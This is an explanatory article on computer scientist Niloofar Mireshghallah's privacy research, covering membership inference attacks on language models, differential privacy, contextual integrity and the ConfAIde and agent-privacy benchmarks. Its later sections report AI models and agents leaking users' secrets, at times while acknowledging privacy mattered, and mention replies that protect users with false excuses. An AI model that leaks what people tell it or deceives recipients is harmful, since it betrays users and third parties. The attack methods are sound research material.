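# Niloofar Mireshghallah: career and research, from UC San Diego to Carnegie Mellon

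## Career outline, honors and the privacy concepts behind the work

Niloofar Mireshghallah is a computer scientist who studies privacy in machine learning. Most of her work concerns language models, which are trained on text to predict the next or missing words and can then write, answer questions and act on instructions. She examines what these models retain from their training text and, increasingly since 2023, what they do with private information that users give them.

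The second line of work has drawn notice outside her own field. In *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (August 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier picked out two papers on the subject, including CIMemories. Mireshghallah and colleagues built CIMemories as a benchmark, or standardized test, of whether an assistant with persistent memory (facts about a user that it stores and draws on in later conversations) keeps those facts out of tasks where they do not belong. *IDP-Bench* (2026) extends CIMemories and similar benchmarks to test how models handle information that concerns several people at once. It calls contextual integrity, the theory behind these benchmarks, "a well-established lens" for judging models on privacy. Mireshghallah describes her 2023 test, ConfAIde, as the first to apply the theory to language models.

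Mireshghallah explains her choice of subject in her profile at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. She writes that she comes from Iran, where government surveillance is a daily reality, and that the prospect of more capable AI being used for surveillance is "personal to me, not abstract."

Mireshghallah explains on her homepage that she used to publish as Fatemeh, her legal name, and now goes by Niloofar, the Farsi word for the lily flower. Some papers, including *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022), use the longer form Fatemehsadat. The title slide of her 2023 talk, *Auditing and Mitigating Safety Risks in Large Language Models*, gives both names, as "Niloofar (Fatemeh)". The earlier names are mainly useful for finding her doctoral work.

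### Timeline

The dates below come from Mireshghallah's CV and homepage.

| Dates | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| September 2014–June 2018 | BSc in computer engineering, Sharif University of Technology, Iran |
| September 2018–June 2020 | MS in computer science, UC San Diego |
| September 2018–April 2023 | PhD in computer science, UC San Diego |
| May 2023–May 2025 | Postdoctoral scholar, University of Washington |
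| May–November 2025 | Research scientist, Fundamental AI Research (FAIR) lab, Meta |
| After leaving Meta in November 2025 | Member of technical staff, humans& (a startup) |
| Fall 2026 (announced start) | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon University |

### Honors

Mireshghallah won the 2020 Collegiate Award of the National Center for Women & Information Technology (NCWIT), a US non-profit. Her University of Washington biography says the award recognized work on privacy-preserving inference, which means hiding the sensitive parts of what a user sends to a model running on someone else's computer. According to her fuller CV, her talk at the award ceremony was on Shredder, a method of this kind from her first years as a doctoral student. In 2021 she was a finalist in the Qualcomm Innovation Fellowship, the chipmaker's competition for doctoral research proposals.

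In 2022 Mireshghallah won the Rising Star in Adversarial Machine Learning award from a research workshop on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on trained models and defenses against them. According to her official biography, she was also selected that year to take part in Rising Stars in EECS, a separate career workshop for young researchers in electrical engineering and computer science. UC San Diego's computer science and engineering department gave her its Excellence in Leadership and Service Award the same year. By then she had been a mentor in the department's undergraduate research program and in two campus groups for women in computing and science. She also took part in the 2022 doctoral consortium of FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

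In 2023, the Momental Foundation named her a finalist for its Mistletoe Research Fellowship, a program for early-career researchers. Her CV lists two 2025 grants of computing resources for research, from Tinker and Modal. It also records that in 2014 she ranked 249th of 223,000 candidates in the mathematics section of Iran's national university entrance exam.

### Memorization and membership inference

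Mathematically, a language model is a probability distribution over sequences of words. Mireshghallah illustrates this in her 2023 slides with the unfinished sentence "The students opened their", for which a model gives some probability to each of "exams", "laptops" and "books". Those probabilities reflect patterns across many texts, so no particular student loses privacy when a model learns them. But if the training text includes the sentence "Mr. Smith has lung cancer", and the model fills in the rest when given only "Mr. Smith has", it has memorized the sentence. Memorization is a model's retention of particular training text, which it may later reproduce word for word or in substance.

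Brown and colleagues warned in 2022 that an adversary can exploit this tendency to extract training data. In the lecture *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*, Mireshghallah (2025) traces how quickly such attacks became practical. In 2019 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini presented work on small, older networks, where the leaks were still hypothetical. By 2021 Carlini had a proof of concept on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In *Differential Privacy*, a talk for lawyers and policy specialists, Mireshghallah (2024) cites a 2023 attack by Milad Nasr and colleagues that recovered more than 10,000 training examples from ChatGPT, including personally identifying information, for about $200 in queries.

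Mireshghallah argues on her homepage that language models memorize text almost entirely through repetition, and that "there is no such thing as one-shot memorization." In her account, apparent recall of something seen once usually turns out to involve a template, a near-copy elsewhere in the data, or a combination of common phrases. She adds that general language ability accounts for more than half of memorized content, which would explain why attempts to remove text from a trained model so often damage the rest of the model. On this view, a model is much more likely to reproduce a clinical note copied into fifty files than one that appears once. Her claim about one-shot memorization is categorical, but it covers only recall of exact wording.

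A model that never outputs Mr. Smith's record may still reveal that the record was in its training data. A membership inference attack is a statistical test of whether it was. The attacker feeds a sentence to the model and computes its loss, the average of −log p over the words, where p is the probability the model gave each word. Predictable text has a low loss, and models tend to have a lower loss on text they trained on. In the simplest attack, the attacker picks a cut-off and classifies any text with a loss below it as a member of the training data. If the cut-off is 2 and "Mr. Smith has lung cancer" has a loss of 1.4, the attacker concludes that the model trained on that sentence.

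That answer alone can do harm. If a model was trained on files from a cancer clinic, learning that Mr. Smith's file was among them reveals his diagnosis. Researchers also use the attack's success rate to measure how much a model leaks about individual records. The attack's weak point is its cut-off. "Have a nice day" scores low in any model, whether or not it was in the training data, while a sentence with a rare drug name may score high even after the model has trained on it. A good test has to correct for how hard each sentence is to predict, a problem Mireshghallah worked on during her PhD.

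### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record changes the distribution of a computation's output only slightly. Mireshghallah explains the idea with a clinical trial that has four participants, including Alice, and finds that smoking causes cancer. If Alice smokes, the finding reveals something unwelcome about her, but it does not leak her record, because the researchers would have reached the same conclusion without her. It would be a leak if an observer could infer "Alice has cancer" only because her record was included.

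The formal version compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. Let M be a randomized algorithm, such as a procedure for training a model, and let S be any set of possible outputs. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Boston University's *Introduction to Differential Privacy* states the definition in this form, and Dwork and Roth's *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* is the standard book-length treatment. ε is the privacy loss or "privacy budget", and smaller values mean stronger protection. δ, normally tiny, is the amount by which the bound may fail. D and D′ can swap places, so the inequality limits changes in both directions.

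When ε = 1 and δ = 0, the factor e^ε is about 2.72. If some output has a 10% chance of appearing when Alice's record is absent, its chance when her record is present must lie between about 3.7% and 27.2%. The same factor limits membership inference, so an attacker who wrongly labels 1% of non-members as members can correctly identify at most 2.7% of members, whatever test they use. At ε = 8 the factor is almost 3,000, and the guarantee would allow that 10% chance to rise to almost 100%. A claim of differential privacy therefore means little without the value of ε. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has published advice on judging such claims in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

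The usual way to apply differential privacy to neural networks is DP-SGD, a training procedure that caps each record's influence on every update and then adds random noise. This reduces accuracy, especially on rare cases, because noise large enough to hide one person also hides any pattern that only a few people share.

A more basic difficulty with text is that the guarantee protects a "record", and it is unclear what counts as one. Each row is a record in a table of census answers, but in prose a record could be a word, a sentence or a whole document. It is also unclear who owns it. Mireshghallah's example is the message "Bob, did you hear about Alice's divorce?" Someone else wrote it and Bob received it, but Alice has the most to lose and may have no record in the dataset.

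In her 2024 talk, she also works through four invented hospital notes. Three describe patients with covid, and two of those mention that the hospital's only CT machine is broken. The fourth describes numbness and brain fog, and remarks that a lumbar puncture requires local anesthesia. She then shows the kind of synthetic notes that a differentially private model might produce from them. These still mention the broken CT machine, which could help identify the source, because it came up more than once, but they lose the harmless and medically useful remark about anesthesia because it came up only once. No real system would train on so few notes, but the example shows how the protection works in practice. It depends on how many records share a pattern, regardless of what the pattern means.

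### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, introduced the privacy theory of contextual integrity in 2004. In a later restatement, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. A flow is appropriate when it follows the norms of the social context the information came from, such as medicine, work or friendship. On her account, privacy does not require secrecy, so people give up no privacy when they tell the tax office what they earn or tell landlords about their finances.

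A full description of an information flow has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information moves. Consent is the most familiar transmission principle; others are confidentiality, legal compulsion and sale.

| Parameter | Flow to a doctor | Flow to an employer |
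|---|---|---|
| Sender | Hospital clinic | Hospital clinic |
| Recipient | The patient's family doctor | The patient's employer |
| Subject | The patient | The patient |
| Information type | Diagnosis of epilepsy | Diagnosis of epilepsy |
| Transmission principle | In confidence | Without the patient's consent |

The diagnosis is equally sensitive in both columns, so a filter that looks for sensitive words would treat the two messages alike. The recipient and the transmission principle distinguish ordinary care from a violation. If the patient asks the clinic to write to the employer and arrange safer duties, the flow may become appropriate even though the recipient is the same.

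In a reference guide in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider describe three possible results of comparing an information flow with the norms: it conforms to them, it breaches them, or no norm covers it. A breach is not necessarily wrong, since a new practice can be better than the old rule. The evaluator then weighs the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the context.

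The employer's case depends largely on that last step. Employers have an interest in knowing about the health of the people they hire, so weighing interests alone could favor either side. Nissenbaum instead considers the purpose of medicine. Patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors, move from one doctor to another, or stay away, which harms their own health and other people's. The same argument can also support reporting a diagnosis of a contagious disease to public health officials against the patient's wishes.

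Nissenbaum reports two objections from critics of the theory. The first is that it gives existing norms the benefit of the doubt, though some may exist because they suit the powerful. In reply, she only hopes that careful evaluation will expose such cases. The second is that five parameters may be too few. Her collaborator Anupam Datta has urged adding a sixth, how the recipient uses the information, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded.

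In the blog post *From Black and White to Gray*, Mireshghallah argues that sharing decisions also vary with the level of detail, the time horizon, the likely consequences and the number of people who will see the information. The same fact can be shared as "I have a health condition", as "I have anxiety" or as the name and daily dose of a drug, and a manager arranging sick leave may need only the vaguest version. She says she likes the field because it is gray. The grayness is a drawback for engineers, because contextual integrity provides no number like ε to prove that a system is safe, and people can disagree about the norm.

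The two approaches also protect information at different times. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes differential privacy as a worst-case guarantee that ignores context, and notes that work on language models had applied it mostly to training data. The paper focuses on inference-time privacy, the protection of what a model is told or can look up while in use. If a user pastes in an email thread that mentions a colleague's epilepsy and asks for a reply to the whole office, noise added during training won't keep the diagnosis out of the reply.

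## Doctoral research at UC San Diego and Microsoft, 2018–2023

Mireshghallah worked on computer hardware before turning to privacy. Her undergraduate research at Sharif, under Hamid Sarbazi-Azad, led to a 2019 journal paper on how real-time systems can survive permanent faults. According to her CV, she joined the Alternative Computing Technologies Lab of Hadi Esmaeilzadeh, her first doctoral adviser, in September 2018, and was a teaching assistant for courses on computer architecture and deep-learning hardware. In August 2020 she joined the lab of Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick, who advised the rest of her PhD, and she left Esmaeilzadeh's lab the next month.

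She first worked with Esmaeilzadeh on protecting the data that users send to a model, then with Berg-Kirkpatrick on what language models retain from their training text.

### Shredder: hiding data from the cloud

An app that classifies photos often sends each photo to a company's server because the neural network is too large for a phone. The company needs to answer only one question about the photo but receives everything in it. Some encryption methods let a server compute on data it cannot read, but they make the computation hundreds or thousands of times slower. In *Shredder*, Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues (2019) proposed a faster method, which they presented at the computer systems conference ASPLOS in 2020.

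The first step is to split the network. A neural network is a series of layers, each passing its results to the next. The phone runs the early layers and the server runs the rest, so the server receives intermediate numbers, called activations, instead of the photo. A later split reveals less about the photo, since each layer discards some detail, but it gives the phone more work.

The activations still contain much of the original information, so the phone adds noise to them. Arbitrary noise strong enough to hide the photo would also ruin the answer. Shredder therefore learns the noise in advance, by the same method that trains neural networks. It leaves the network's own weights alone and adjusts only the noise values, to minimize

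classification error − α · Σ|nᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the noise added to the i-th activation, and α is the weight given to privacy. The first term penalizes noise that changes the answer, and the second rewards large noise. The noise therefore grows where it has little effect on the answer. Repeating the training produces 20 noise distributions. For every new photo, the phone picks one at random and draws fresh values from it, which makes the noise hard for the server to predict and subtract.

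The paper uses mutual information to measure what the server can still learn, here the number of bits that the data sent reveals about the user's input. For LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, Shredder reduced this from 301.84 bits to 18.9 and lowered accuracy by 1.34 points. Across six networks, five for images and one for text, the paper reports an average accuracy loss of 1.58% and an average fall in mutual information of 74.70%, though the six falls it lists average about 72%. Shredder was also 1.79 times faster on average than sending everything to the server over Wi-Fi, because the activations were usually smaller than the original input.

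A large average reduction in information can still leave some users exposed, because what remains might include exactly what a particular user wanted to hide. Mireshghallah and colleagues acknowledge that Shredder doesn't guarantee each user a specific amount of privacy. Shredder also requires the provider to let part of its network run on the phone.

The follow-up, *Not All Features Are Equal* (Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues, 2020), removed that requirement. It presented Cloak, which modifies the input itself. Cloak learns how much noise can be added to each pixel without harming the prediction, then replaces the least important pixels with constant values. The paper, which appeared at the Web Conference in 2021, reports that Cloak reduced mutual information by 85.01% with a 1.42% loss of accuracy.

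In a more direct test, the researchers masked photos of faces so that a server could still detect smiles, then tried to work out from the masked photos whether each person wore glasses or had black hair. With 95.6% of the features suppressed, their classifiers did little better than guessing, and smile detection lost 5.16% accuracy. When they retrained the classifiers on masked photos, as a determined attacker would, they had to suppress 98.3% of the features to defeat them. This lowered smile-detection accuracy from an original 91.8% to 78.9%, a much larger loss than the headline figure suggests.

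Mireshghallah and Esmaeilzadeh are the inventors on a resulting US patent, number 11,288,379, for methods of protecting data privacy when neural networks process it.

### Membership inference against masked language models

Masked language models, such as Google's BERT, learn by filling in words hidden from a sentence. By 2022 researchers had trained versions of BERT on hospital notes, and several studies had concluded that these models leaked little about their training data. In *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (2022), Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues argued that the attacks in those studies had been too weak. Those attacks had relied only on the model's loss, which is low for any predictable sentence.

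The remedy was to compare the target model with a reference model trained on similar text from elsewhere. For a text s, the attacker computes

L(s) = log [p_reference(s) / p_target(s)]

and classifies s as a member of the training data if L(s) is at or below a threshold t. A strongly negative value means that the target finds the text much more likely than the reference does. Since both models find an easy sentence easy, its difficulty largely cancels out.

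BERT does not directly give a probability for a whole sentence, so the authors used a substitute called energy. To compute it, they hid 15% of the words at random, added up −log p for the hidden words, and averaged the total over several random choices of which words to hide. Likely text has low energy. Subtracting the reference's energy from the target's gives L(s), apart from a constant that can be left out because it is the same for every text.

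The following numbers are invented:

| Text | In the training data? | Target energy | Reference energy | L(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Have a nice day" | No | 2.0 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| A note naming a rare drug | Yes | 6.0 | 9.0 | −3.0 |

An attacker who looks only at the target and calls anything below 3.0 a member misclassifies both texts, while the ratio test with a threshold of −1.5 classifies both correctly. In practice, the attacker chooses a false-positive rate, which is the share of texts from outside the training data that the test may wrongly flag, and then runs the test on such texts to find the threshold that gives that rate.

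Mireshghallah and her co-authors attacked ClinicalBERT models trained on 1.2 million records from about 46,500 patients, using a BERT model trained on biomedical literature as the reference. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random member of the training data above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The new attack had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.66 for the older attack. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the new attack found 79.2% of members and the older one found 15.6%. Combining all of a patient's notes raised the AUC to 0.99 for the new attack and 0.92 for the older one.

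These results refuted the claim that masked models were safe, but they do not show that an attacker could reliably identify patients in every setting. Half of the texts in the test came from the training data. If only one candidate note in 100 had come from it, about 93% of the attacker's positive results would have been wrong at the same error rates. The models were also small by later standards, and Mireshghallah returned to membership inference on much larger ones as a postdoc.

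### Memorization and fine-tuning

Many organizations fine-tune an existing language model instead of training one from scratch. This means training it further on a smaller collection of their own text, which is often more sensitive than the web pages used in the original training. In *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods*, Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues (2022) compared three ways of fine-tuning GPT-2, a model from 2019: updating all 124 million parameters, updating only the "head" (the final layer, which predicts the next word), and updating only adapters, small modules inserted between the existing parts.

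They again used a membership inference attack with a reference model, at a 10% false positive rate. The figures below are for models fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, with similar predictive performance.

| Method | Parameters updated | Training texts the attack identified |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | 38.6 million | 81.6% |
| Full model | 124.4 million | 19.2% |
| Larger adapters | 7.1 million | 16.8% |
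| Smaller adapters | 0.9 million | 15.2% |

Tuning the head alone led to by far the most memorization, although it changed less than a third of the parameters. The other figures are not far above the 10% that the attack would flag by mistake. The authors suggested that the head might be more likely to store text directly because it is where the model predicts the next word.

A second measure gave less uniform results. The researchers inserted the phrase "the secret number is 940955" into the training text 50 times and calculated its exposure, a score of how easily an attacker could extract it. Extraction is reliable at a score of about 20. The head scored between 10.8 and 12.0 on the three datasets, but the larger adapters scored higher on two of them, reaching 14.5 on a set of emails from the energy company Enron. The smaller adapters had the lowest exposure on all three. It therefore isn't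 safe to assume that every adapter protects the data.

The study also found that, for part of training, the model kept memorizing its training text after it had stopped improving on new text. Developers can avoid some of that memorization by stopping training earlier, with little loss of performance on new text.

Later researchers pointed out limits to the comparison. *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) notes that the comparison used only next-word prediction, whereas developers commonly fine-tune models for other tasks. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) adds to the comparison methods that learn a prompt and leave the model's parameters fixed. The 2022 ranking is best read as applying to GPT-2 and the fine-tuning methods common at the time.

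### The case against sanitization and differential privacy

Both 2022 studies measured leakage of training data. That year Mireshghallah also wrote *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* with Hannah Brown, Katherine Lee, Reza Shokri and Florian Tramèr for the FAccT conference. They asked whether preventing such leakage would be enough to protect privacy. The paper lists its authors alphabetically, so the order does not indicate how much each contributed.

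Brown and colleagues argue that a model preserves privacy only if it reveals private information in the right contexts and to the right people. People do this without forgetting what they know, as when a friend remembers a secret and decides whom to tell. Developers of language models had mostly relied instead on data sanitization, which removes private details before training, or on training with differential privacy.

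Sanitization works only if someone can specify what private information looks like and software can find it. Software can find a phone number in the usual format but may miss one with the digits spelled out. Private information in ordinary prose is even harder to find. In Brown and colleagues' example, Alice texts Bob about her divorce, and Bob asks about custody of her children. A filter might delete Alice's message but keep Bob's, which reveals the same secret. Filters also ignore context, such as whether a sentence comes from a public post or a message to a crisis counselor.

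Differential privacy does not depend on recognizing secrets, but it is hard to decide what counts as a record. One Enron employee emailed his wife's social security number to a colleague to arrange insurance. Even if a record includes everything a person has written, removing the wife's record would not remove her number.

The guarantee also weakens when several people discuss the same secret. A guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for a group of k records. With ε = 1, it limits the change in an output's probability to a factor of 2.7 for one record, but only to a factor of about 22,000 for ten people's records that contain the same secret. A secret can remain sensitive even when many people know it. For example, more than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial records, for over a year before publication.

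"What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?" recommends training language models only on text explicitly intended for public use. This excludes much of the web, including leaked emails and posts that people later deleted. Asking users for consent would not solve the problem, because one person cannot consent on another's behalf. The paper does present fine-tuning a model on someone's private text as promising, if the model stays on that person's device and nobody else uses it.

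Their argument is a convincing criticism of companies that train on private messages and promise users that differential privacy will keep their secrets safe, but a less convincing reason to do without differential privacy. The guarantee holds against every attack on the trained model, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. That matters a great deal if attacks keep improving, as Brown and colleagues warn they will. They also concede that training with differential privacy is better than training without it, and that actual leakage is often well below the mathematical limit, which here is a factor of 22,000.

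Differential privacy also works well when a secret belongs to one record, as with a search history or a diagnosis in a patient's file. Mireshghallah and colleagues recommended it for this reason when they reported their attack on the hospital models, and noted that removing identifying details offers no comparable guarantee.

The paper's alternative also has a boundary problem. Bob might want everyone to read his blog post about Alice's divorce. To exclude that post, someone would have to judge whether everyone mentioned in a text would accept its publication, and according to the paper, software cannot make that kind of judgment. Public text is also a poor substitute for clinical notes if a hospital needs a model that can read them. Differential privacy is therefore better seen as a minimum safeguard for private text than as an alternative to choosing the text carefully.

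### Internships

Mireshghallah used differential privacy in her own work at Microsoft, both before and after the FAccT paper. Mireshghallah's CV lists these internships:

| Dates | Employer and group | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| June–September 2019 | Western Digital, research and development | Anand Kulkarni |
| June–September 2020 | Microsoft Research, Knowledge Technologies and Intelligent Experiences | Robert Sim, Huseyin Inan |
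| June–September 2021 | Microsoft Research, Language and Intelligent Assistance | Dimitrios Dimitriadis, Robert Sim |
| January–March 2022 | Microsoft Research, Algorithms | Sergey Yekhanin, Arturs Backurs |
| June 2022–July 2023 | Microsoft Semantic Machines | Richard Shin, Yu Su, Tatsunori Hashimoto, Jason Eisner |

Mireshghallah's CV lists no paper or patent from Western Digital, a data storage company. She and her 2021 mentors published UserIdentifier, a method for adapting sentiment analysis to individual users. She worked part-time at Semantic Machines from fall 2022 to fall 2023, though her homepage gives a slightly later end date.

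The 2020 internship led to *Privacy Regularization* (2021), in which Mireshghallah, Inan and colleagues looked for an alternative to differential privacy. They trained a small next-word model on corporate emails alongside a second network, which was trained to identify each email's author from the model's internal state. The model was penalized whenever the second network did better than a uniform guess. Under differential privacy, the loss of predictive quality differed by 29 points between the five users with the most emails and the five with the fewest, compared with 7 points under the new method.

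The comparison has a serious weakness because its differentially private model offered no meaningful privacy guarantee. Keeping the model usable meant adding so little noise that ε was practically infinite. At an ε of about 7, the model became almost useless.

*Differentially Private Model Compression* (2022), by Mireshghallah, Backurs and colleagues, made differential privacy look more practical. Companies often shrink a model before they release it, and the usual methods use the private training data again, so the privacy budget has to cover that step too. The researchers fine-tuned BERT for four language-understanding tasks with ε below 4.25 and reached an average score of 85.2. A model half the size, trained to imitate the first, scored about 80. Pruning worked better, because they could set half of the weights to zero and keep nearly full performance.

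These were classification tasks, which are easier than predicting emails word by word, and BERT had already learned general English from public text. The guarantee covered only the private data used afterward, so it did not address the concern raised in the FAccT paper about publicly accessible text that was never meant for training.

Developers at Semantic Machines could not read what users asked a digital assistant, so they could not see where it failed. In *Privacy-Preserving Domain Adaptation of Semantic Parsers*, Mireshghallah, Su and colleagues (2022) generated artificial requests that developers could read instead. A semantic parser turns a request such as "What's the weather in New York?" into a small, tree-structured program. The researchers trained one differentially private model to produce these trees and another to write a request to fit each tree. Developers could then generate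 as many examples as they liked, because producing more output from a differentially private model does not weaken its privacy guarantee.

They tested the method on two public research datasets in place of private user data. At ε = 3, the artificial requests covered 80% of the 25 most common functions in the real ones, compared with 64% for a single model trained directly on the real requests. They reported an overall accuracy gain of 8.5 points when they used the artificial data to teach a parser a function it lacked.

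On her homepage, Mireshghallah presents work of this kind as a way to keep the rare phrasings and minority patterns that standard differential privacy tends to erase. The work leaves open what should count as a record. Each training example was a single request, so someone who mentioned the same illness in ten requests would have weaker protection than the stated ε suggests.

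## Postdoctoral research at the University of Washington, 2023–2025

Mireshghallah moved to the University of Washington in May 2023 as a postdoctoral scholar with Yejin Choi and Yulia Tsvetkov, who both worked on natural language processing. ChatGPT had come out six months earlier, and people were already pasting emails, medical questions and work documents into it. Her research turned increasingly to how models handle such material.

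Reza Shokri of the National University of Singapore, who had co-written two of Mireshghallah's 2022 papers, joined her on ConfAIde, as did Hyunwoo Kim and Maarten Sap, both then at the Allen Institute for AI. Pang Wei Koh of the University of Washington worked with her on text sanitization. A. Feder Cooper and Katherine Lee, who led a project on law and machine unlearning, both worked with her on membership inference.

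### ConfAIde

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, the paper that introduced the ConfAIde test, was a Spotlight at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. Mireshghallah and colleagues built the test in four tiers. In the first two, a model has to judge privacy, and in the last two, it has to write something without giving away a secret.

| Tier | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rate how sensitive people find a type of information | The state of your health |
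| 2 | Rate whether an information flow meets people's expectations | Your doctor collects health information to diagnose and treat you |
| 3 | Write what a character should say | Emma helped Oliver through a rare blood disease, and they kept it to themselves. Jack now tells Emma that he has the same disease |
| 4 | Summarize a meeting for everyone who attended, or list one person's action items | Before Kate arrives, Alice mentions Kate's serious health concerns in confidence, then tells the group how much funding is left |

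The researchers collected crowd workers' answers for the first three tiers to compare with the models'. Tier 3 has 270 scenarios. A reply counted as a leak if it named the person whose secret it was. As a check, a second model tried to identify that person from the reply alone, which gave similar leak rates. Tier 4 has 20 invented meeting transcripts, and software searched each summary for the exact words of the secret and of the information that everyone needed. The researchers instructed the models to respect privacy.

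GPT-4's ratings in Tier 1 closely followed people's, with a correlation of 0.86 (1 is perfect), but it did much worse when it had to write.

| Result | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 3: leaked the secret in at least one of ten runs | 22% | 93% |
| Tier 4 summaries: leaked the secret, average over ten runs | 39% | 57% |
| Tier 4 summaries: leaked the secret in at least one of ten runs | 80% | 85% |
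| Tier 4 summaries: left out the information everyone needed | 10% | 27% |

The paper's best-known finding is that GPT-4 revealed private information 39% of the time in contexts where people would not. That figure comes from the meeting summaries, for which the researchers collected no human answers. They assumed that a person would keep the secret, because the speakers in each transcript explicitly ask for that. The assumption is reasonable, but the figure is based on only 20 transcripts. The human evidence is better in Tier 3, where most crowd workers preferred to disclose the secret in only 9 of the 270 scenarios.

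ChatGPT often leaked secrets that it could recognize as secrets. It gave the wrong answer in only 4% of the Tier 3 scenarios when asked directly whether sharing the information was acceptable. The researchers then asked the models to work step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting), but GPT-4's leak rate in the meeting summaries went from 39% to 40%, and ChatGPT's rose from 57% to 61%. In about half of the Tier 3 failures they inspected, ChatGPT acknowledged in its reasoning that privacy mattered but revealed the secret anyway. In another 38%, it wrongly assumed that the listener already knew. The researchers concluded that prompts and output filters would not be enough, and that models needed a better grasp of who knows what.

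### Tests of newer models

GPT-4 and the original ChatGPT are now several generations old, so their leak rates do not describe current assistants. Current assistants also have more to leak, because many are AI agents that can open a user's email, calendar and files. *AgentCIScope*, an October 2026 benchmark of such agents, found frequent leaks even with the newest models. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, completed 97.1% of its tasks and leaked private information on 32.5%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leaked on 36.9% of tasks in one agent program and 45.0% in another, so the leak rate also depends on the software around the model. Because the tasks differ from ConfAIde's, these percentages can't show whether models have become better or worse since 2023.

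Leak rates also vary widely between capable models. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on 117 everyday requests, such as sending a colleague the office supplies from a shopping list that also contains personal items. The agents leaked in 67.9% of scenarios on average. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%, though both completed most of the tasks. These rates overstate everyday risk because the researchers searched for scenarios in which other models had leaked. They are more useful for comparing models.

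What counts as a leak can also be debatable. In one live run, the user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check a to-do list and message Nora "with the remaining". The agent sent all 12 items, including ones about a vet, a dry cleaner and an outside business contact. Goel and Gurevych counted this as a serious violation, but the request could be read as asking for all 12.

Tests of a single reply can miss leaks that emerge over time. In *AgentCIScope*, repeating the tasks raised the share on which Claude Opus 5 leaked at least once from 32.5% to 46.0%. *Loose Lips* (2026) turned CIMemories into 4,410 conversations between pairs of agents and found that some models leaked up to three times as much over six turns as over one. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) placed agents with private user profiles in a simulated social network, where OpenAI models leaked at a rate of 45.3%, compared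 with 19.95% on the single-turn CIMemories test. Even with explicit privacy instructions, the rate stayed above 37.8%.

Follow-up questions are one reason. In *Say Something Else*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models draft replies for users who wanted to withhold private information, and a simulated recipient then asked two ordinary follow-up questions. When the models had been told to stay vague, the share of private details that an observer could guess exactly rose by an average of 11.8 percentage points after the follow-ups. Replies that gave a false but plausible reason protected the details best under questioning. But an assistant that protects its user this way is lying to the recipient, which many users and companies would not accept.

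ConfAIde's pessimistic conclusion about prompting has held up less well. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reason specifically about contextual integrity lowered its leak rate from 30.4% to 23.1% on PrivacyLens, another privacy benchmark. Goel and Gurevych asked agents to name the recipient, and the norms that apply to that recipient, before writing anything. Across three models, the leak rate on attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the agents completed more tasks. Reasoning seems to help when the prompt directs it at who will receive the information, but it doesn't help in general, since the models in *Loose Lips* leaked more with reasoning than without it. The test cases were deliberately hard, but an agent that leaks on about one attempt in six is still not ready to handle medical records unsupervised.

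### Membership inference on large language models

Mireshghallah's 2022 attack on hospital models had an AUC of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing. Those models had been trained on the same data many times. Mireshghallah co-authored *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether such attacks also work on models trained about once on a vast amount of text. The paper appeared at COLM, a conference on language models.

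They attacked Pythia, a family of open models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's training data, a collection called the Pile, is public, so the researchers knew which texts were in it. They tried five attacks. The simplest used the model's loss on a text, and the others adjusted or replaced that loss, for example by comparing it with a reference model's loss. On the Pile as a whole, the best attack on the largest model reached an AUC of only 0.558. No attack exceeded 0.6 on any type of text except code from GitHub.

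One of the paper's two explanations is that a single text leaves little trace when a model is trained on it about once among billions of words. In a separate set of models trained repeatedly on the same data, the attacks became steadily more successful as the number of passes increased.

The second is that non-members share so much wording with members that the distinction between them is unclear. In Wikipedia articles outside the training set, an average of 32.5% of seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data. When the researchers kept only non-members with little overlap, the loss attack's AUC on Wikipedia rose from 0.516 to 0.666. Code fits this explanation less well, since it had the most overlap but also the most successful attacks.

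These findings also cast doubt on earlier reports of success. Some researchers had used texts written after a model's training cut-off as non-members. When Duan and colleagues did the same with Wikipedia articles from August 2023 onward, the score of their best attack rose from 0.579 to 0.796. The attack was partly detecting the age of the text, through new names and topics, rather than membership.

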